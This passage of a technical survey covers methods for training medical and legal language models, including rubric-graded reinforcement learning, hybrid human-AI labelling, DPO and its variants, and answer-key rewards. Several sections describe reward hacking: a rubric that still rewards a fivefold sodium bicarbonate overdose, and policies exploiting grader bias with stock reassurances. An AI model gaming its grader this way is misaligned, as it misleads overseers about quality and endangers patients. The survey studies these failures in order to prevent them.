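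The answer earns 14 of 23 points, a reward of 0.61. Suppose another answer shows the same calculation, discusses every blood value and recommends all 780 mEq, about five times the safe dose. It loses the points for the dose, the explanation and the fault, but if the grader gives full credit for the steps, it still earns 13 points, or 0.57. If the other answers in its GRPO group score lower, training will make this dangerous answer more likely. The rubric has the right criteria, but an expert would need to change the weights or add a large penalty, as in ProMedical.

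Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs below, the grader received the whole rubric and gave a single rating, a method that had worked better overall than the weighted sum.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| AI rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
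| AI-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics that an AI model wrote from reference answers worked as well as rubrics written by people. This strongly supports letting AI models do most of the work, although the reference answers contained expert knowledge. The rubrics' margin over unaided AI ratings may also be somewhat inflated, because HealthBench scores answers against rubrics too.

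### What experts do instead

When a physician writes a criterion for a question, such as "recommends about 150 mEq over four hours", the grader can apply it to every answer the policy gives to that question, whereas a physician's comparison of two answers covers only those two. Experts can therefore spend their time writing and correcting criteria and checking samples of the grader's work.

In ClinAlign, two physicians worked on each AI-drafted rubric. They agreed after one round of revision in 75.3% of cases, and no rubric needed more than three rounds. One of the 119 principles drawn from these rubrics covers questions that only an examination or test can settle. Under this principle, the model should state the limits of its advice, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk way to find out more.

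On the same training questions, rubrics based on these principles gave the small model a HealthBench score of 51.1, compared with 51.0 for the physician-revised rubrics. On medical reasoning, the model scored 42.2 with the principle-based rubrics and 46.1 with the physician-revised ones, so physicians' attention to individual questions may still have helped. However, Lyu and colleagues also found that, for a fixed amount of compute, training on more distinct questions worked better than repeating fewer of them. AI-written rubrics make it much cheaper to add questions.

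Experts may not need long to improve the instructions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes using disagreements between several AI models to find where a codebook, the written guide for labelling data, needs expert attention. A few hours of expert work produced a better codebook than months of conventional annotation and revision.

*ResidencyRL* (2026) reports the most impressive clinical result. It trained a model through reinforcement learning in simulated conversations with patients, using an AI grader and rubrics. In a blind comparison on 97 cases, clinicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 10.3%. The two models tied on empathy and tone in 62% of cases. Because clinicians made these judgments, the improvement cannot be merely higher scores from the AI grader used in training.

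But the comparison does not include a model trained on clinicians' labels, so it cannot show that AI feedback works as well as theirs. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), none of the clinical models it reviews has been compared with such a model using independent clinical measures. Researchers running that test would have to change only the source of the labels and justify in advance how much worse the AI-labelled model could be and still be acceptable.

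### Sending only the hard cases to people

Lee and colleagues tried combining human and AI feedback and found no improvement over human feedback alone. Later work suggests that the result depends on which pairs people label. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, train a router to decide which pairs should go to people and which to an AI model. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find the difficult pairs with a reward model:

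1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the developers train a reward model on these labels.
2. For each pair, they calculate the margin, which is the reward of the answer that GPT-4o preferred minus the reward of the other.
3. They keep pairs with a large positive margin, where the reward model agrees with the label. If the margin is strongly negative, they reverse the label.
4. People label some of the pairs with small or moderately negative margins, and the developers leave out many of the other doubtful pairs.
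5. The developers train a new reward model on the cleaned data, counting each human label several times, and repeat the process.

The method is possible because a reward model learns the most common patterns in its training labels first. A label that conflicts with those patterns gets a low margin even though the model was trained on it.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on general dialogue (HH-RLHF) and Reddit summaries (TL;DR), using the datasets' own labels in place of new human annotation. Human labels on 6% of the dialogue pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and labels on 7% of the summary pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. They then used the resulting reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained policies on the relabelled data with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge, preferred each policy to the SFT model.

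| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels on hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In dialogue, AI labels alone did not improve on SFT, and human labels helped more on hard pairs than on the same number of random pairs. Xu and colleagues think the hybrid of AI and human labels did better than human labels alone because it left out noisy pairs.

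The method can miss errors that the AI labeller makes consistently, which matters more in specialist fields. If GPT-4o always prefers the answer that orders more tests, the reward model will learn this preference and give those pairs large positive margins, so no person will see them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore recommends random audits that include AI-labelled cases, and a record of where each label came from. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes such a system for annotating clinical trial documents, in which experts review the AI judge's low-confidence decisions and a random sample of the data. These audits can be small. If 2% of the AI labels are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake, though experts would need a larger sample to recognise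 a pattern.

### What the grader has to get right

AI feedback can work in a specialist field only if either the grader or whoever writes its rubrics knows the field. A good rubric makes grading easier, since checking whether an answer recommends 150 mEq takes little medical knowledge, but the rubric has to be right. In the bicarbonate example, the AI-written rubric rewards answers for using a base deficit of 40, although the patient's other blood values imply a deficit of about 23 by the usual formula. A policy that recalculated the deficit to correct this discrepancy would lose points.

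Experts may be especially useful for listing serious mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about faults from their AI-written rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the model that wrote the rubrics had not anticipated the most important errors, and that doing so often takes human intuition and expertise.

A grader can misapply even a good rubric. Lyu and colleagues tested graders on 11,446 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Qwen3-4B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 76.4% of them and Qwen3-32B on 87.6%, while a model seven times larger agreed on only 87.9%. They chose the 32B model. GPT-4.1 was the standard, so these figures do not measure agreement with physicians.

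The grader must also stay accurate as the policy is trained on its scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. More answers average out the noise, but training can increase the bias because the policy earns more reward by exploiting it. Bai and colleagues saw this in 2022, when overtrained models began adding stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts. Experts can inspect a fixed set of AI labels before training starts, but a grader that scores answers during training gives the policy repeated chances to exploit its errors. Experts need to keep checking such a grader's scores on the policy's newest answers, because it may be less accurate on them than on the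 starting model's answers.

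## The case for direct preference optimisation

DPO is almost as simple to run as SFT, so it suits a hospital research group that has a few thousand comparisons from its own specialists, a single server, and nobody who has run PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and proved that, under certain assumptions, it leads to the same policy as RLHF.

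### Deriving the loss

The formula for the best policy under a given reward can be inverted to calculate the rewards for which a given policy would be best. This lets developers fit the policy to the comparisons without estimating the rewards first.

1. The best policy is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible answers for anyone to compute it.
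2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it.
4. The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training, π, and looks for the parameters that make the experts' choices most probable.

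The loss for a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l is therefore

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by β log(π / π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made an answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable.

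In the seizure example, the SFT model writes answer A 20% of the time, the rewards are 2 and 1, and with β = 1 the best policy writes A 40% of the time. A's implicit reward is log(0.405 / 0.2) = 0.70 and B's is log(0.595 / 0.8) = −0.30. Both are 1.30 lower than the original rewards, because log Z is 1.30, but they still differ by 1. DPO starts from the preferences instead. If clinicians compare the answers many times and prefer A in 73% of the comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy writes A 40% of the time, as in RLHF.

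Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A pair gets more weight the more the implicit reward favours the rejected answer. The weight is about 0.05 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected answer's, and about 0.95 when it is 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

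### When DPO matches RLHF

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO has the same trouble as a reward model when preferences are cyclic or experts want different things. The proof also requires β to be above zero and the reference model to give every answer some probability. Language models meet the second condition, but the probability can be minute, and Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for such answers. This could affect pairs in which a specialist wrote the preferred answer in a style that the model never uses.

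Two further assumptions are less realistic. The derivation assumes the policy can take any probability distribution, but a real network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update to one answer also changes others. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a minimum. Most expert datasets have only one label per pair, and if A wins its only comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between A and B grows. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on β, which is one reason a model can get worse when DPO runs too long. PPO, by contrast, applies its KL penalty to the policy's own answers throughout training.

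The proof therefore covers an ideal case, and only experiments can show whether DPO works as well as RLHF in practice. The first experiments favoured DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summary above the human-written one 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When human evaluators compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. When the same models summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training, DPO again did better, with a win rate of 36% compared with 26% for PPO.

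Rafailov and colleagues used models of at most 6 billion parameters, and their PPO baselines may have been weak. In the dialogue experiment, they found no settings at which a publicly available PPO model did better than the base model. That may only show that PPO is easy to get wrong, but for a group with no experience of PPO, this difficulty is itself an argument for DPO.

### Fixed data and modest hardware

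DPO keeps only two of PPO's four models in memory, the policy and the reference model. Because the preference pairs never change, a team can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, save them, and remove that model from memory. DPO also saves the time PPO takes to generate answers during training.

Direct preference optimisation also has fewer settings to tune. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summaries, with almost no experimentation. OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends starting at around 1, though its worked example uses 0.1. The right value evidently varies, but each trial takes little compute.

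A fixed dataset also simplifies expert supervision. Specialists can read every pair before training starts, and a second team can repeat the run on the same data. The OpenAI guide suggests using thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, though its example uses 500 synthetic pairs to teach a customer service model a friendlier tone. It recommends DPO for qualities such as tone, style and clarity, and advises against using it to teach completely new tasks. A group whose model lacks medical knowledge will therefore need another training method first.

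Some expert judgments can each produce several preference pairs. In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five small AI graders to rate simulated psychiatric consultations for qualities such as empathy and diagnostic rigour. Five large models first assessed each part of a consultation, giving reasons and a rating from 1 to 5. When too few models agreed on the rating, a clinician chose the best assessment. Assessments with the same rating as the clinician's choice became preferred answers, and the rest became rejected ones. If two of the five had that rating, the clinician's decision produced six pairs, since each of the two preferred answers could be paired with each of the three rejected ones.

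After SFT and DPO, the graders' agreement with experts was 0.944 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.904 for crowdworkers and 0.677 for general models given the rubric in a prompt. This result shows that a pipeline ending in DPO can bring 8-billion-parameter models close to specialists on a narrow task. SFT also contributed to the result, so it does not measure what DPO added.

SFT usually comes first because the derivation assumes that the reference model could have written the answers in the dataset. When Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model, they fine-tuned one on the preferred answers and used it as the reference. Google's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends the same step and says that one or two passes over the preferred answers are typically enough.

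### Correcting one known error

DPO is especially convenient when a team knows exactly which mistake it wants to remove. For example, models that write reports on chest X-rays often mention earlier scans they were not given, because they learn from real reports, in which radiologists routinely compare a scan with the patient's previous one. A model that has only one image may write that an opacity has increased. A radiologist has to find and delete such lines, and a line such as "cardiac size is unchanged" does not indicate whether the heart is a normal size.

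Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, built pairs to correct this. They took 20,000 real reports that contained the letters "compar", as in "comparison", and used each as the rejected answer. GPT-4 then edited the report line by line to make the preferred answer:

- It copied lines that did not depend on an earlier scan.
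- It rewrote lines that partly depended on one, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present".
- It deleted lines that meant nothing without one, such as "No change from prior image".

This left 19,806 usable pairs. Radiologists helped to compile a list of telltale phrases, but they did not have to compare any reports.

The two reports in a pair are mostly identical, and Banerjee and colleagues worried that standard DPO would penalise the correct lines in the rejected report along with the false ones. They therefore also tried a weighted loss, which replaces the log-probability of a report with

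Σ w_i · log π(line i | image and earlier lines),

where w_i is 1 for lines that GPT-4 rewrote or deleted, and for their replacements, and γ for all other lines. They tested γ = 1, which is standard DPO, γ = 0.5, and γ = 0, which ignores the unchanged lines. The worry applies only to part of the report. Up to the first difference, the two reports have the same text in the same context, so their log-probabilities cancel exactly in the standard loss. After it, the same line has a different context in each report, and the cancellation is only approximate.

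DPO reduced the number of lines that mentioned non-existent scans by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, with little change in automatic measures of clinical accuracy. This is a large effect given that GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references to earlier scans from the training reports. The references it missed appear in both reports of a pair, so they mostly cancel out when DPO compares the two, whereas SFT on the edited reports would have taught the model to copy them.

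Banerjee and colleagues counted references to earlier scans by searching for key terms, so they could have missed references with unusual wording. The training might also suppress accurate comparisons with an earlier scan, which a hospital would want to keep if it can show the model that scan.

### Commercial services

A team without its own hardware can pay a company to run DPO, but the options are shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the company's fine-tuning platform lost access to it on 7 May 2026, and active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* lists only GPT-4.1 models for DPO, and these date from April 2025. OpenAI keeps a fine-tuned model running until it retires the base model, and it set 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of them.

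Google and Microsoft have announced no such closure. Google's *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite. Google's documentation still described the service in August 2026, with a limit of 10 million training examples. Microsoft (2026) published a guide to DPO on its Foundry platform in February and still listed DPO as one of its three fine-tuning methods in May. An open-weight model is safer for a medical product that needs to stay the same for years, because the team keeps the trained weights and no supplier can retire them.

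### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability since the start of training. Training can widen this gap by making the preferred answer more probable, but it can also make both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further. The table shows these changes for β = 0.1.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap | Loss |
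|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.31 |
| −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.31 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but the preferred answer has become about 150 times more likely (e^5 ≈ 148) in one and about 150 times less likely in the other. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's likelihood "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

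A fall of this size may do no harm. Spread evenly over an answer of 300 tokens, it makes each token only 1.7% less probable, and the model doesn't need to repeat the training answer word for word. Whether it does harm depends on which answers become more probable instead. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability shifts to answers that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

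They produced both kinds using one-word responses. The model read a statement and replied with a single token indicating whether it agreed. After SFT, they trained it with DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the probability shifted to variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

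The explanation lies in how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and the model gives the token a high probability when the model's internal state points in a similar direction. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes much of the component they share, which stands for disagreement. The remaining direction may have little to do with disagreement and can even point towards "Yes".

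The same thing happened with full answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and the team marked refusals as preferred to other answers. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. For those pairs, a reward model picked the better refusal. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

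Expert comparisons can easily involve two similar answers. After good SFT, a medical model will often write two acceptable answers, and the clinician chooses the one with the better explanation. If both recommend imaging and an EEG after a first seizure, lowering the rejected answer's probability also pushes against the shared recommendation. Some of the probability could move to answers that recommend neither test. This is an extrapolation, since Razin and colleagues did not test clinical answers. They also note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, where such displacement is probably benign in most cases.

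Similar wording alone is a poor guide to the risk. A physician who corrects one dose creates two almost identical texts, and earlier work had suggested that such pairs cause displacement. But when Razin and colleagues sorted pairs by the number of edits between the answers, the number did not predict which ones caused it. A measure based on the model's internal vectors did:

CHES = h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖².

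Here h_w is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and h_l is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is high when h_l points in the same direction as h_w and is at least as long. The team trained models on 512-pair sets with different scores. The higher the scores, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, though with the lowest scores it rose. Calculating the scores takes one pass over the data, so developers can check their pairs before training.

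### Keeping the preferred answer probable

Pal and colleagues proposed a variant called DPO-Positive in 2024 to address the problem. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) describes it as adding a term that keeps the preferred answer's probability high relative to the reference model. If the term subtracts any fall in the preferred answer's log-probability from the gap, the gap in the last row of the table counts as 5 instead of 10, and the loss is 0.47 instead of 0.31. Raising the preferred answer by 5 and lowering the rejected one by 5 still gives a loss of 0.31, so training now favours that solution.

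A more common remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ · log π(y_w|x), to the loss. If λ is 0.1, a fall of 5 in the preferred answer's log-probability adds 0.5 to the loss, more than the 0.38 by which the DPO loss falls in the example. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals.

But a more probable preferred answer does not guarantee a better model. Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related losses, and used a reward model to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Quality rose with the probability of the preferred answers only up to a point, and then fell. Models that gave the preferred answers slightly lower probabilities wrote more varied answers and coped better with new prompts, while those that gave them higher probabilities recalled facts better. In medicine, where a model must recall exact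 doses, better recall may justify a stronger SFT term than a general assistant needs. DPO-Positive and the SFT term work best as guards against large falls in the probability of preferred answers, and pushing that probability as high as possible would defeat the purpose of learning from comparisons.

Filtering the pairs worked better than the SFT term in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose well above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Discarding 85% or more of the pairs matters little when a program labels them, but physicians judged ClinAlign's 7,034 questions, and the same filter would leave about 350 to 1,050 of them.

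Choosing better pairs before the experts see them would be cheaper. DPO caused no displacement on a human-labelled set of refusals and other answers from many different models. A medical team could likewise sample answers from several models and skip pairs in which both answers make the same recommendation. But it would then lose the finer judgments about explanation and emphasis, which are a large part of what clinicians' preferences can teach. For such judgments, an SFT term and regular checks of the trained model's own answers seem better than a strict filter.

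### Length bias and later variants

DPO can also make answers needlessly long. Its implicit reward adds up the changes in log-probability over an answer's tokens. If training makes every token 1% more probable, a 100-token answer gains about 1 in log-probability and a 400-token answer gains about 4. When experts tend to choose longer answers, training can therefore lower the loss quickly by favouring features that long answers share. Clinicians' explanations in MedArena showed that they often value detail, so some of the extra length may be welcome, but the loss does not distinguish useful detail from padding.

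AI labels may add to length bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, and had to add conciseness to its instructions. Filtering by CHES score can also worsen the bias. Pairs with low scores tend to have a longer preferred answer, so a filter without the adjustment for length would keep mostly pairs that reward length. Length bias and displacement are separate problems. Shi and colleagues found no obvious relation between the probability of the preferred answers and the length of the model's own answers, so an SFT term is unlikely to fix both.

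SimPO (simple preference optimisation) addresses length by scoring each answer on its average log-probability per token instead of the sum. It also drops the reference model, which saves memory but removes the baseline that DPO uses to limit how far the policy moves. In its place, SimPO requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) addresses the problem of a loss that never reaches a minimum. Its squared loss pushes the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target, so widening the gap beyond that target does not reduce the loss. Both answers can still become less probable, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well.

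KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) instead changes the kind of data needed. Each answer needs only a label of "good" or "bad", with no second answer to compare. A radiology department that records whether its doctors accept or reject each draft report already has such labels and could use them for KTO.

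## The case for example answers and checkable rewards instead of preferences

Many tasks in medicine, law and finance have a right answer, such as sorting hospital notes by diagnosis or extracting figures from company filings. A team that already has the right answers can use SFT to train a model to imitate them, or reward the model for reaching them, without asking anyone which of two answers is better. SFT remains the dominant way to build medical models, according to *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025).

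### Where SFT was enough

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tested what DPO adds to SFT. They trained two small general models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, separately for each of four tasks:

- **Classification:** decide whether a patient with white blood cells in the urine also has the symptoms of a urinary tract infection (300 training examples).
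- **Clinical reasoning:** answer open-ended versions of medical licensing questions, with physicians marking the answers (4,095 examples).
- **Summarisation:** condense a hospital discharge note into two or three sentences, with GPT-4 rating the result from 1 to 5 (4,500 examples).
- **Triage:** decide whether a patient's message is urgent, and whether a physician or a medical assistant should respond (1,300 examples).

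For each task they picked the best SFT model on a development set, trained it further with DPO, and compared the versions on new examples. The table gives accuracy for reasoning, the average rating for summaries, and F1 for the rest. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Llama 3: base | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Mistral: base | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
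| Classification | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summarisation | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Triage: who responds | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

(For Mistral's choice of responder after SFT, the paper's abstract gives 0.52 instead of 0.58.)

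On classification, 300 examples brought both models close to a perfect score, and DPO added nothing. DPO clearly helped with reasoning and with choosing a responder. It helped Llama 3 but not Mistral on urgency, and its gains on summaries were statistically significant but small. DPO needed two to four times as many GPU-hours as SFT, but the extra compute is a weak argument against DPO at this scale, since 1,000 steps on summaries took less than three hours on one GPU.

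### What DPO added

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word association, while DPO produces "deeper comprehension" because the model also learns from wrong answers. Their preference pairs only weakly support this.

In triage, the rejected answer was the other label. A model trained to answer "physician" more often must answer "medical assistant" less often, so the rejected answer adds no information. Yet DPO brought its largest gains in the choice of responder. SFT had hardly improved Llama 3 on this task, so the SFT run may have stopped too early or used poor settings. The study did not continue SFT for as long as the DPO run, which would have been a useful control.

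For summaries, GPT-4 wrote all the preferred answers, Llama 2 7B wrote all the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded the results. *DCRM* (2025) describes this type of dataset, in which the preferred answer always comes from the stronger model and nobody compares the two answers themselves. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO learns from such data. If preferred and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the loss is

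π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

Savage and colleagues tried several values of β, including 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. If GPT-4 is twice as likely as Llama 2 to write a summary, that summary gains a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, over one that both models are equally likely to write. DPO therefore exaggerates any difference between the two models, including stylistic habits unrelated to medicine. GPT-4 was also the grader, so a gain of about a tenth of a point could come from writing more like GPT-4.

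The formula also shows that DPO can have the same target as SFT. If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π_ref and π_l cancel and the best policy is π_w, which is what SFT on the preferred answers aims for. Pan and colleagues found in experiments that better preferred answers consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. This suggests that contrast with bad answers is not the main source of DPO's benefit.

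Clinical reasoning is the best evidence for DPO in the study, because physicians marked the answers and the rejected answers contained something new. The rejected answers were wrong options chosen at random from the original multiple-choice questions, and exam writers design these options to be tempting. But a model can benefit from them without understanding more. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can dominate the training, so DPO may mainly have taught the models to avoid common wrong answers. In *MedLLM*, DPO on right and wrong exam options multiplied the average gap in log-probability between them by 5.2 but raised average accuracy only from 37.0% to 38.4%. *MedLLM* concludes that DPO mostly sharpened distinctions the model could already make. However, that model had only 0.1 billion parameters, so it had little medical knowledge to draw on.

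A fifth task appears only in an earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The models had to find the cause of a patient's low blood sodium from three laboratory values, in cases with otherwise identical wording. Word association can't help here, so deeper comprehension should have shown an advantage. Both models started with an F1 of 0.18. They scored 0.18 and 0.16 after SFT, and 0.27 and 0.16 after DPO, with no significant gain from DPO. Giving every patient the same diagnosis would produce an F1 of about 0.17, averaged over three equally common diagnoses. The failure may only reflect small models' trouble with numbers, but it is hard to reconcile with the comprehension explanation.

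A simpler explanation is that DPO gave the models more training on the same questions and, in one task, useful information about which answers are wrong. None of this required an expert to compare two answers. The labels for the reasoning pairs came from an answer key, which reinforcement learning can use directly.

### Learning from an answer key

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs only the correct final answers, so nobody has to write out the reasoning. But if the policy never reaches the right answer at the start of training, it gets the same reward every time and learns nothing.

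Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, deal with this by adding example answers to reinforcement learning. Their method, OnePO, starts from a base model without any SFT. A stronger "teacher" model writes one answer to each training question in advance. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a question, and all eight receive a reward, as does the teacher's answer.
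2. If the teacher's answer scores higher than all eight, it replaces one of them at random. Otherwise it plays no part in the update.
3. GRPO calculates the advantages within the group and updates the policy.

The teacher's answers are dropped from training as the policy learns to produce better ones. When Chen and colleagues kept them in every group instead, the model scored 52.7 on HealthBench rather than 65.4. That was close to the 51.9 scored by GPT-5 Chat, the teacher in that experiment.

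Learning from the teacher's answers also requires a change to GRPO, because their most instructive tokens are often ones that the policy would almost never write. If such a token has a probability of 0.001 and the ratio's upper limit is 1.28, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.00128. OnePO therefore puts a floor under the denominator of the ratio:

ρ = π_new / max(π_old, 0.1).

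The objective now rises until the token's probability reaches 0.128, but the gradient of ρ is proportional to that probability, so it is still tiny for a rare token. For rare tokens in answers with a positive advantage, OnePO therefore multiplies the term by 0.1/π_new, treating this factor as a constant. This cancels the small probability and leaves a gradient of Â · ∇ log π_new, which is the SFT gradient weighted by the advantage. Once the policy gives a token a probability of at least 0.1, neither correction applies.

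In a toy experiment, the teacher's answers described a fictional drug as the most powerful medicine of 2026. The policy received a reward of 0.5 for repeating this claim and 1.0 for identifying the drug as fictional. Pure reinforcement learning stayed at zero because the policy never generated the drug's name. SFT followed by reinforcement learning stalled at 0.5, while OnePO reached 1.0.

### Results in medicine and law

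Half of the 20,000 medical training questions were multiple-choice with an answer key. GPT-5 Chat wrote the other half and their rubrics from published case reports, and an AI grader with 8 billion parameters marked the policy's answers to these questions. The medical runs therefore used no preference pairs, but half of their questions relied on AI feedback. The legal runs used 10,000 multiple-choice questions and only checkable rewards.

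The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B-Base in medicine and Qwen3-4B-Base in law. Medbullets is a multiple-choice medical test, and LexEval and LawBench test Chinese law. The SFT, SFT-plus-reinforcement-learning and OnePO runs in each field used the same teacher's answers.

| Training | HealthBench | Medbullets | LexEval | LawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.1 | 30.7 | 18.6 | 41.8 |
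| SFT | 36.8 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Pure reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 63.5 | 50.7 | 64.5 |
| OnePO | 67.2 | 65.2 | 51.9 | 67.4 |

Pure reinforcement learning did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning on all four tests. OnePO added another 1.2 to 2.9 points. Chen and colleagues present OnePO as a way to do without SFT; it has no SFT step but still depends on example answers. The results favour combining examples with rewards over using either alone.

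Training with checkable rewards mostly improved performance on the kind of task being checked. In a separate comparison, training on the multiple-choice half of the data alone raised the Medbullets score to 64.5 but raised HealthBench only from 22.1 to 24.2. Training on the open-ended half alone gave 44.8 on Medbullets and 63.7 on HealthBench, and the full set gave 64.0 and 65.4. *MedPsy* reported a similar pattern. Exam questions are therefore a poor substitute for rubrics or preferences when the goal is a good written answer to a clinician.

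With more data and larger starting models, the same method produced HuatuoGPT-3. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, a set of real clinical tasks with scores adjusted for length, compared with 62.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On MedXpertQA, a difficult multiple-choice test, it scored 48.1, compared with 64.4 for GPT-6 Astra. The training rubrics follow HealthBench's format, which probably helps explain why the model does so much better on HealthBench Professional than on MedXpertQA.

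SFT can provide most of the improvement when examples are plentiful. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 2.73 million training examples on Chinese law. The questions and answers came from court documents, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning between them. Ordinary SFT would give 900 tokens of reasoning nine times the weight of a 100-token verdict, so the team averaged the loss over each part separately and then combined the two averages. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on ChJGBench, a test based on 3,462 real cases.

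| Training | ChJGBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.641 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.740 |
| SFT with separate averages | 0.767 |
| The same, then GRPO | 0.768 |
| The same, then the team's own reinforcement learning method | 0.779 |
| The team's own method, without SFT | 0.674 |

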